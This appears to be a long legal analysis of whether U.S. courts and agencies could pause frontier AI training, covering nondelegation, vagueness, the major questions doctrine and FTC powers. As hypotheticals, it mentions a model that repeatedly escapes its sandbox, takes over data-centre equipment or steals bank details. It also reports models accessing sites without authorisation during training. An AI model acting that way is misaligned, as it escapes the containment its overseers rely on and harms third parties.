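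The Court declined to tighten the rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress did not cap the payments, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much to collect. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. It asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress had said which services and users to support, and the Court read the statute's requirement that funding be "sufficient" as a ceiling as well as a floor. Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, was in the majority.

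Under that test, the clause on advanced AI would probably survive. The secretary would adjust the threshold every year, much as the President adjusted duties in *Hampton*. A court could also infer limits from the bill's purpose, as Kagan did in *Gundy*, and hold that the secretary could not call a spam filter advanced. Congress could easily remove the doubt by setting a minimum threshold and requiring the secretary to choose a threshold each year that covers systems at least as capable as those that took 10^25 operations to train when the law was passed. The secretary's job would then be mostly to find facts, which even Gorsuch would allow.

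Gorsuch would have a stronger objection to the charter system. The department would decide how safe a model must be before anyone may build it, which is arguably the main policy question in the debate and harder to call a detail. But under *Whitman* and *Consumers' Research*, it would probably be enough for Congress to instruct the department to ensure safe and secure development and to list the dangers it had in mind.

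The Kill Switch bill is less carefully drafted. It would have the secretary of homeland security rewrite the definitions of the covered companies and technology every year. It lists factors to consider, such as national security and the burden on small businesses, along with any others the secretary thinks relevant. It does not give an aim for the new definitions. A court would probably find one in the rest of the bill, but the drafters could have stated it in a sentence.

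Courts are more cautious about delegation when criminal penalties are involved, but they can still allow it. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court considered a law that let the attorney general ban a new drug for a year, with a possible six-month extension, when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a drug called Euphoria while it was temporarily banned. They argued that only Congress could create a crime. The Court left open whether Congress must give more guidance when a law carries criminal penalties, and held unanimously that it had given enough here. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act closely resembles this one. It is temporary and requires an imminent danger, and PRIA's summary gives figures for deaths and damage that are more precise than anything in the drug law.

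### Would a developer know what is forbidden?

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and it must not leave police and prosecutors to make up the standard. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held an Oklahoma law too vague to enforce. The law made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than "the current rate" of wages in "the locality", but workers doing the same job earned different amounts, and nobody could say where a locality ended.

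A ban on training runs above 10^26 operations avoids this problem because the developer can calculate the total before starting and a prosecutor can check it afterwards. Congress could specify in one sentence of the statute whether reinforcement learning counts toward the total.

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence to include any system with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A ban based on this definition has the same defect as Oklahoma's "current rate". People's abilities vary widely, so a model that is better than the average adult at contract law may be much worse than a good lawyer. The definition leaves open how many domains make a broad range, and whether the model may use a search engine and a calculator when tested. It also includes systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach this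 level.

The sponsors tightened the definition before they introduced the bill. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints their press release of 23 September, which defines a superintelligent system as one that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model that only equals human performance would now be lawful under this part of the definition. But a court still could not tell which people to compare the model with, or apply "most" without a list of domains.

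The government would have some good replies to a vagueness challenge. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court said that a law is vague if nobody can say what fact it depends on, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Government lawyers would argue that superhuman ability is only hard to prove, and that experts could testify about it. They could also cite *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where the Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation because companies can plan ahead and ask officials what a rule means. A developer that advertised its model as better than people at nearly everything would also have trouble claiming it did not know that the law applied.

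These replies would be stronger if the penalty were a fine. Courts are stricter about prison terms, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law even though the defendant's crimes were serious. The law imposed at least 15 years on people caught with guns after three convictions for violent felonies, and it counted as violent any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky that was. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that ask juries to judge how risky a person's actual conduct was. A jury deciding whether a model exceeds human performance would have a real system to judge, which helps the government, but it would still have to imagine the human to compare it with.

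Timing makes this worse for developers, because a company could start a training run in good faith and learn only at the end that it had built something illegal. The House bill requires recklessness for certain offences, which generally means the defendant knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. That would protect a developer who was honestly surprised, but not one who knew the model would be powerful and could not tell what level of power the law forbade.

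The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar presents the bill as a ban on systems with these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because violators could go to prison. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, developers would have fair warning that their models were illegal, but prosecutors would be choosing which companies to charge when all of them had broken the law.

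### Why not use compute alone?

Given these difficulties, Congress might prefer to forget about capabilities and regulate computation. The trouble is that computation is not what frightens anyone. Suppose better methods halve the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24

operations in three years, and developers could train it well below a fixed threshold of 10^25. The same threshold might also catch a large model for weather forecasting that could not hurt anybody. A capability definition would cover a dangerous model however cheaply the developer had made it.

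LawAI, a legal research institute, defends numerical thresholds in its comments on a draft California report about frontier AI. It compares them to speed limits, which governments set all the time even though choosing 65 miles an hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. It agrees that legislators will need to update the numbers. The FRONTIER Act seems to allow only increases. PRIA reports that an official could raise the Act's thresholds after a review at least every two years, and mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds protects small developers as large training runs become common, but it does not address models that become dangerous with less computation.

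Congress could use a compute threshold to regulate the start of training, because developers can apply it in advance, and capability tests to regulate release, when there is a finished model to examine. The department could publish the tests and pass marks beforehand so that nobody had to guess what "human performance" meant.

The FRONTIER Act handles dangers that no test anticipates better than the superintelligence ban does. Its phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" is also loose, but the commerce secretary would use it to decide when to act. A developer would commit the crime only by wilfully disobeying an emergency order that named the model and specified what the developer had to stop.

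## Can an agency find the power to impose a pause in an old statute?

If Congress passes none of these bills, an agency that wanted to stop AI training would have to find the power in an existing law. An attempt to impose a general freeze this way would probably fail. Congress wrote the likely candidates decades ago for other dangers, and since 2021 the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let agencies use such laws to control large parts of the economy. An order against one dangerous training run would have a better chance, but the agency would still need a statute that covers the danger.

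### Who decides what the statute means?

A developer would first argue that the agency's statute does not authorise a pause. Until 2024, the agency would have had an advantage. Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read it differently. An agency with power over "hazards" could have argued that the word was ambiguous and reasonably covered a large training run.

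The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal officials had required herring boat owners to pay for observers on board, although the fisheries statute did not clearly authorize this. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's experience. Congress may still leave an agency some discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate", but courts will decide how far that discretion extends.

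Ambiguity in a statute therefore no longer helps an agency, and it can defeat the agency's claim to power over a very important matter. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Justice Gorsuch called the *Chevron* rule "nearly the opposite" of this doctrine in a 2026 opinion excerpted in the casebook *Constitutional Law* (Barnett and Blackman, 2026).

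### Evictions, vaccines and coal

One of the leading cases concerns a moratorium on evictions. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent during the pandemic. It renewed the ban several times, and in August 2021 it issued a new version that covered at least 80% of the country. The CDC relied on a 1944 statute that authorises regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of communicable diseases. It reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with other people and spread the virus.

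In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled against the CDC's eviction ban by six votes to three. The majority noted that the statute goes on to list measures such as fumigation and the destruction of infected animals, which act directly on a disease, whereas evictions affect its spread only indirectly. It added that even if the text were ambiguous, the scale of the claimed power would count against the CDC. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which gave some idea of the sums at stake, and no earlier regulation under the statute had come close in size. The majority also asked where the power would end, and whether the CDC could order free grocery deliveries to the sick or make manufacturers provide free computers so that people could work from home. The dissenters thought the statute's broad words covered the ban.

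The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost a similar case five months later. Its 1970 statute is meant to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" and allows emergency standards when workers face grave danger from harmful agents or new hazards. OSHA told employers with at least 100 workers to require each worker either to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or to take weekly tests and wear a mask. The rule covered 84 million people. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked it, again by six to three. The majority said OSHA could regulate the dangers of work, but not a danger that people also face at home, at school and at sports events. In half a century, OSHA had never adopted a public health rule this broad.

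Developers would find this reasoning useful. A dangerous AI model might harm the engineers who train it, but most of its potential victims work elsewhere.

The Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base certain emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015, the EPA decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It set the limits so low that coal plants would have had to produce less or pay for cleaner generation elsewhere. The Court held, by six to three, that the EPA lacked this power. The majority accepted that such a scheme could fit the definition of "system", but wanted clearer authorisation. The EPA had previously used the provision to make plants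 run more cleanly, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes itself.

### What did the tariff case decide?

The same six justices formed the majority in all three cases. They split three to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025, citing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That 1977 law lets the President "regulate … importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. Trump put a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners and at one point raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%.

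The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. The majority based its holding on the text of IEEPA, which lists nine things the President may do, from investigating a transaction to prohibiting it, and does not mention tariffs or duties. To "regulate" something does not ordinarily mean to tax it, and the government could not name any other federal statute in which the word has that meaning. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits, such as a maximum rate or a deadline. Because a ban is not a tax, this reasoning does not directly settle whether an agency could ban AI training.

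Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They pointed out that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's nearly fifty years. They also cited the government's own claim that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, far more than the sums in the eviction case. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the law, such as blocking a transfer or prohibiting a purchase, and found that, apart from the one in dispute, none raised revenue.

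Gorsuch and Barrett disagreed about what the doctrine is. Barrett had earlier imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park for two days and stays overnight in a hotel. Barrett thinks common sense shows that the parent did not mean this, although other clues, such as park tickets left on the counter, could change the answer. She sees the doctrine as a way to find the most natural reading of a statute. Gorsuch replied that the parent's words do cover the trip, because amusement parks are fun. In his view, the babysitter lacked permission because people who act for others need clear authorization to do something extraordinary. He thinks the Constitution imposes a similar rule on officials, because it gives lawmaking power to Congress.

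Barrett's version is somewhat easier for an agency to satisfy because she would consider a wider range of clues. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that her support for the doctrine has become "nominal at best". He adds that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts would have decided the case differently without the doctrine, and concludes that the doctrine may matter less in future than it once seemed to.

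This does little to help an agency planning a training freeze. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, still accept the doctrine for domestic matters, so six of the nine justices who decided *Learning Resources* would apply some version of it to a domestic agency. The other three tend to read broad statutes more generously, but Kagan's opinion shows that they too will reject a claimed power that does not fit the rest of the law.

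### Would an emergency or a foreign threat help?

The government argued in the tariff case that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them to give officials flexibility. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rejected this argument. The Court had already rejected the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when six justices held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of debt. Roberts added that dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago.

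Mark and Scher suggest that emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Whether they do depends on which emergency statute the government uses. Strong evidence of danger could help show that the statute's conditions have been met, but under *Nebraska* it would not broaden the meaning of vague words.

The argument about foreign affairs is less settled, because no majority has resolved it. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs statutes. He argued that Congress deliberately gives Presidents broad discretion in this area and that the Court had never before used the doctrine there. Gorsuch would relax it only where the Constitution gives the President some power of his own over the subject, as it does over the armed forces. Roberts refused to make an exception for tariffs but did not decide whether to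 make one for other powers. Kagan and the justices who joined her did not need to take a side.

Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, turns Gorsuch's view into a practical test of whether the President has any power left when the statute does not authorise the action. The President almost certainly has no such power to ban commercial training inside the United States, as *Youngstown* suggests. Del Terzo thinks the government has a better case when it restricts technology with clear military uses, because the President is commander in chief.

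Even Kavanaugh's wider exception might not help an agency that used a domestic safety law. He stressed that the tariffs fell on imports, not on goods made in America. A training freeze would fall mainly on American companies using American data centres, even if officials were also worried about China. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 student note in the Harvard Law Review, warns that recent administrations have presented measures to the public as help for domestic industry and then defended them in court as foreign policy. It argues that courts should apply the doctrine to such measures. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the doctrine by mentioning a foreign rival, which it could do for almost any policy on advanced technology.

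### A freeze on all training above 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued a rule freezing all training runs above 10^26 FLOP for six months. Its 1972 statute lets it ban a consumer product that poses "an unreasonable risk of injury" when no safety standard would protect the public adequately. The Commission would argue that people use AI models at home and that a dangerous model could hurt millions of users.

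A court might reject this without using the major questions doctrine. The power to ban products covers those that companies distribute or will distribute, and a model in training may never be released. The statute also defines a product as an "article", a word that more naturally describes a physical object, such as a toaster, than a list of numbers. If the judge thought the text could still cover training, the doctrine would matter.

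The government could try to make the economic effect look small. By the earlier estimate for Nvidia H100s, a run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the run costs

70 million × $2 = $140 million

Even fifty such runs would cost only $7 billion, and a freeze would only delay them, but developers would also count idle data centres, lost sales and investments that made sense only if they could train better models. The justices who applied the doctrine in *Learning Resources* considered the government's projections for the whole economy, not just the duties themselves. Political significance also counts, and Congress is already arguing about whether to allow a pause. A court would have little trouble calling this a major question.

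The freeze would also be new. The Commission has banned products such as lawn darts, in 1988, but it has never used its statute to stop a company from doing computations. Government lawyers could fairly reply that nobody was training frontier models in 1972, so the Commission had no earlier chance to act. Kavanaugh's tariff dissent similarly argued that IEEPA was not a "use-it-or-lose-it" law. But COVID-19 was new as well, and the majority in *NFIB* still counted it against OSHA that the agency had never issued a similar rule.

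Developers might add that Congress has considered stopping AI training but has not done so. In *West Virginia*, the Court treated repeated refusals by Congress as evidence that the EPA lacked the power it claimed. This evidence is weaker for AI so far, because the bills that could stop training are recent and still at an early stage. It would be stronger if Congress voted several of them down.

The freeze would also fit poorly with the Commission's ordinary work, because its staff know how to test toys and household appliances but not how to judge which training runs are dangerous. The Commerce Department would be a more natural choice, since one of its centres has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, but that expertise does not give the department authority to forbid training.

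The statute would not have to mention AI. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh agreed in the tariff case that Congress does not need to use specific words, and Gorsuch said that "tax on imported goods" would have been as good as "tariff". A power to suspend the development of dangerous computer systems would probably be clear enough to authorize a training freeze, but a general power over unsafe products probably would not be. This is why Mark and Scher cite the doctrine when they conclude that agencies need new legislation.

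### What about stopping one dangerous run?

Instead of a general freeze, a government lawyer might defend a narrower order, such as one requiring a developer to stop a training run for 30 days because the model repeatedly breaks out of its sandbox. Safety regulators often issue orders of this kind. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and it did not need a new act of Congress to do so. An order against one run would delay one company and cost it some money, but would not restrict other developers.

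The case law supports this argument. In *NFIB*, the majority said that OSHA could still protect workers whose jobs exposed them to special risks from COVID-19, such as researchers who handled the virus. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccine rule for workers at health facilities that take federal money. The statute referred only to health and safety, not vaccines, but hospitals already had to follow federal rules on preventing infection, and a vaccine rule was a fairly natural addition.

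A narrow order could well escape the major questions doctrine, but it would still need a legal basis, because agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. The Federal Aviation Administration could ground the 737 MAX because Congress had put it in charge of aircraft safety. No agency has been given similar authority over the safety of AI training. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would look for the best reading of whatever statute the agency cited, and even a narrow order would be unlawful if the statute, read that way, did not authorize it.

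Whether OSHA could have a training run stopped depends heavily on the facts. The agency can ask a federal judge to stop workplace conditions that could cause death or serious injury before its normal procedures could remove the danger. If a model in training took over a data centre's cooling equipment and put technicians in danger, OSHA could plausibly use this power to have the run stopped. It could not easily use the power against a run in which the model was attacking another company's network, even if the attack threatened far more people, because the power covers only dangers at a workplace.

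The agency would also have to keep its reasons narrow. In the eviction case, the majority considered what else the CDC could do if its argument were right. If an agency says that a training run is dangerous because the model is powerful, the same argument would let it stop every frontier developer, and a court may treat the order as the start of a general freeze. A narrower reason, such as that the model escaped three times in a week, would not extend to developers whose models had not escaped. Issuing separate orders to every large developer would raise the same problem as a general freeze.

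Keeping the order short would help less than keeping it narrow. The CDC's last eviction ban was due to run for only two months, and OSHA's emergency standards can last no more than six, yet both agencies lost. A short order may still survive for practical reasons. In June 2021, Kavanaugh thought the CDC had exceeded its powers, but he cast the deciding vote to leave an earlier version of the ban in place because it had only a few weeks left.

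## Could the Federal Trade Commission halt training to protect consumers?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal consumer-protection law, probably could not halt AI training across the industry. It might be able to stop one developer's training run if the run was already hurting people. The FTC's statute is broader than those the CDC and OSHA relied on. Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to most kinds of business and bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC explained in a 1980 policy statement that Congress deliberately used general words because any list of forbidden practices would soon be out of date and leave loopholes. But in 1994 Congress limited what the FTC may call unfair, and a model that nobody has used is hard to fit within those limits.

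The FTC lacks jurisdiction over some developers. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2022) defines corporations to include only organisations that carry on business for their own profit or that of their members. A non-profit university that trained a model for research and never sold it would probably not qualify, so the FTC would have to bring its case against a company.

### Is it unfair to train a dangerous model?

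Under the 1994 limit in 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if it proves that the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose a company begins a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the FTC says that the finished model could help criminals attack banks. The FTC could easily show that consumers cannot avoid the injury. People can normally avoid a bad product by not buying it, but the banks' customers never chose the model and cannot cancel it. It would not matter that they had no dealings with the developer. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held a website liable for letting people create cheques without verifying that they controlled the bank account, even though fraudsters had written the cheques and most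 of the account holders they harmed had never used the site.

The injury itself is much harder to prove. The 1980 statement rules out "merely speculative harms", although it accepts that a significant risk of concrete harm may be enough. Training does not rob a bank. The company has to finish the run, the model has to have the feared ability, the company has to release the model or lose control of it, and then somebody has to use it successfully. Suppose the FTC's experts put the chances of these four steps at 90%, 20%, 50% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is

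0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.009

or just under 1%. If the attack would cost consumers $100 billion, the expected loss is $900 million, which is certainly substantial. But most people would not call something with a 1% chance "likely".

The FTC has argued that harm can be "likely" even when its probability is low, if the harm would be great. It ruled this way in 2016 against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients through a file-sharing program. The FTC could not identify anyone who had suffered identity theft as a result. The Eleventh Circuit put the order on hold that November and doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 it threw the order out for another reason, without settling what "likely" means.

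A federal judge in California took a similar view in *FTC v. D-Link* (2017). The FTC had accused D-Link of selling routers and cameras with poor security. The judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC alleged that buyers were at risk but did not identify anyone whose data had been stolen. Unlike those devices, a model in training has not yet reached consumers.

The FTC would have a better case if the training run itself was causing damage. Events in 2026 have made this easier to imagine. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI has told schools and government agencies that its models accessed their websites without authorisation during training. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models read public information on sites including the Securities and Exchange Commission's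 and did not take private data. Reading public information is not a substantial injury to consumers. But if a model in training stole people's bank details, the FTC would have an actual injury and would not need to predict one. The unfair practice would be the developer's failure to contain its model. A judge might stop the run until the developer fixed the problem, but would have little reason to stop it for longer.

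The FTC would also have to compare the injury with the benefits of training. Under the 1980 statement, it counts the costs of its own remedy too, including weaker incentives to innovate. Suppose the new model would be worth an extra $5 a month to each of 50 million subscribers. A six-month delay would cost them

50 million × $5 × 6 = $1.5 billion

which is more than the expected loss of $900 million, so on these figures the run would not be unfair. If the experts doubled the chance of the last step from 10% to 20%, the expected loss would rise to $1.8 billion and the answer would change. Nobody can measure that chance accurately, and a developer's lawyers would spend days cross-examining the expert who had estimated it.

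The FTC's past practice also counts against taking on this job. The 1980 statement says that FTC action may not be appropriate when another agency has primary responsibility for a health or safety matter. As an example, it cites a petition for a disclosure rule on aerosol propellants, which the FTC turned down because bodies with more expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. The FTC could reply that no other agency has primary responsibility for AI training. But the FTC's staff mostly deal with more familiar problems. In testimony to the Senate, the FTC (2026) reported receiving more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in a single fiscal year.

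### Would a false promise or a released product be easier?

The FTC could also accuse a developer of deception. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company that trains a model without telling the public has not made a claim. But if a company falsely advertises that outside experts test every model before release, the FTC has an ordinary deception case.

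Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump’s AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, notes that the FTC has successfully pursued companies for exaggerated or fraudulent claims about what their AI can do. He thinks the power it used in those cases is a poor fit for the outputs of AI models, because outputs usually cannot be proved false the way a scam can.

A developer might publicly promise to stop training if a model shows some dangerous ability, and then continue anyway. The FTC could call that deceptive if it could show that the promise mattered to customers. But the usual remedy is an order not to mislead people again, and the developer could comply by withdrawing the promise and continuing to train.

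Unfairness is also easier to prove once a system is in use. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed innocent customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. Shoppers could not avoid this because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system. The company agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. This was a moratorium on an AI system, but it applied only to one consenting retailer's use of existing technology.

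### What happened when someone asked the FTC for a pause?

In March 2023, the same month as the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research group in Washington, asked the FTC to act against GPT-4. Its complaint, *In the matter of OpenAI* (2023), called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety".

CAIDP based much of its case on OpenAI's own documents, in which OpenAI had warned that GPT-4 could reinforce harmful stereotypes and had listed disinformation, weapons proliferation and cybersecurity among its dangers. CAIDP argued that the company had released the model knowing of these dangers, and that it should not escape responsibility by publishing a usage policy and telling customers to add disclaimers.

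CAIDP's legal theory also relied on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the United States had endorsed, and on the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 300 experts and 70 organisations had endorsed. CAIDP called both sets of international guidelines "established public policies", a phrase from 45(n). But as it acknowledged in a footnote, public policy may not be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair under that provision. The FTC also said in its 1980 statement that any policy it relies on heavily should come from formal sources such as statutes or court decisions. Voluntary guidelines would therefore add little to a weak case about injury.

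CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT models, to require independent assessment before any new release, and to start writing baseline rules for generative AI. It did not ask the FTC to stop training, so even if the FTC had granted the whole request, OpenAI could have kept training its next model while GPT-4 awaited approval.

The FTC opened an investigation instead. CAIDP added to its complaint on 10 July, and within days newspapers had a copy of the FTC's demand for information, according to Logan's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). CIO Dive reported that the FTC made 49 multipart requests, including one for a description of the data OpenAI had used to train each large language model since mid-2020. The FTC was investigating whether the company had broken consumer-protection law by scraping public data and publishing false information, according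 to Hamilton's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (2023). The timing suggests that CAIDP may have influenced the FTC, but other groups and the plaintiffs in several lawsuits were raising similar concerns.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any charge or settlement as a result, and OpenAI kept releasing new models. In October 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the FTC to seek an injunction against OpenAI. The complaint from this second non-profit concerned both the development and release of OpenAI's products. The FTC does not appear to have sought the injunction.

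The 2023 investigation produced a clear statement of the case against applying Section 5 to training. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the FTC's chair in September 2023 that computer code "apart from its use by a consumer" cannot violate Section 5. He added that the FTC had traditionally looked at the harm caused by using a product rather than at the product's design. He compared the new approach to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call list.

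Cruz went too far. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC found it unfair for a company to sell tractors without properly warning that hot fuel could spray out when the tank was opened. The danger came from the design, and it had burned only about a dozen people, one of them fatally, across more than a million tractors. Section 45(n) also allows the FTC to act before anyone is hurt, because it covers practices "likely to cause" injury. But in *International Harvester*, farmers were already using the tractors and some had been burned. To stop a training run because of what the model might do later, the FTC would need to go well beyond that case.

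### Stopping one company

If the FTC had a good case against a developer, it could proceed in two ways. The first is to issue its own complaint, which it could do once it had "reason to believe" that the company was breaking the law and that a case would be in the public interest. An administrative judge inside the agency would hold a hearing, and the commissioners would review the decision and could then order the company to stop. The company could appeal to a federal court. A contested case often takes more than a year, while the training run in the example might take 90 days.

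Most companies the FTC pursues settle. LawAI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the FTC could use settlements to build something like a licensing system, one developer at a time. The agency would copy its campaign on data security, in which companies agreed to follow good practices and let outsiders audit them. The memo presents this as a stopgap and considers the FTC unlikely to use its powers for licensing. It also notes that commentators have called Section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

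The order would also have to be specific. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the LabMD order in 2018 because the order told the laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme without saying what that meant, so no court could have judged whether LabMD was obeying. An order to "train models safely" would have the same problem, but an order to stop a named run until the developer had disconnected it from the internet would avoid it.

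The FTC could act faster under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law that the FTC enforces. Getting the injunction might take days or weeks. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win its case and whether an injunction would be in the public interest. The FTC must then start an administrative case within 20 days or the injunction lapses. In suitable cases, it can ask the court for a permanent injunction instead.

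The Supreme Court limited the FTC's power under Section 13(b) in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday-loan companies had misled borrowers about what they would have to repay, and a lower court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed because Section 13(b) lets courts issue injunctions but not order monetary relief. The decision does not prevent the FTC from using Section 13(b) to stop a training run, since the Court read the section as a way to stop present and future violations. But if the judge refused to issue an injunction and the developer finished the model, the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to take the profits later.

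The FTC could also have trouble winning a case against a developer that had already paused a dangerous run. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the Third Circuit dismissed a case about conduct that had ended years earlier, because the company was neither breaking the law nor about to. The developer could make the same argument. The FTC would then need evidence that the developer was about to resume the run without fixing the problem, such as a start date in an internal schedule.

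None of this makes the injury easier to prove. A judge who thinks a 1% chance of harm is not "likely" will also expect the FTC to lose, and will refuse the injunction.

### Can the FTC make a developer delete its model?

The FTC has made companies destroy AI models, which sounds more drastic than pausing training. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its users' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled many users about whether they could turn facial recognition off, and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the models it had built with users' photos.

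The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission, which violated a separate law on children's privacy. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms they had derived from the data. The Rite Aid settlement also required the company to delete customers' images and the models it had made with them.

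The rationale is that a company should not keep what it gained from breaking the law. In the first two cases, the company had obtained or kept data illegally, and the model was what it gained. The FTC could seek the same remedy against a frontier developer if it could show that the developer had obtained important training data unlawfully. A developer ordered to delete a model trained with 10^26 operations would lose the months spent on the run and, by the earlier estimate, about $140 million in computing.

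A company that received a deletion order could immediately start training again with lawful data. The order deals with how the company made one model and does not limit how powerful the replacement may be. It would not apply to competitors, and it would not help against a dangerous model whose developer had paid for all of its training data. If all the large developers had used the same unlawful source, the FTC could bring a case against each of them, but the resulting orders would set them back by different amounts and at different times.

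The legal basis for ordering deletion is also uncertain. The companies in all three cases agreed to the orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on an unwilling defendant. A developer facing the loss of its flagship model would have much more reason to fight an order than the maker of a photo app did. Citing *AMG*, it might argue that destroying a finished model punishes past conduct. The FTC would reply that each further use of the model continues the original violation.

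### Could the FTC write a rule for the whole industry?

Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the FTC make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. A rule could apply to all commercial developers at once, so it is the only tool here that could produce a general pause. Congress also made it slow. The FTC has to

- publish an advance notice, take comments and inform two congressional committees
- have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", from its own past orders or evidence of a widespread pattern
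- publish the proposed rule and, if it would have a large economic effect, an analysis of the costs, benefits and alternatives
- hold an informal hearing if anyone asks, with cross-examination on important disputed facts
- define the banned practice "with specificity" and support the rule with substantial evidence.

The FTC has finished some recent rules in about two years, but older ones took much longer, so rulemaking would be too slow to impose a six-month pause in an emergency.

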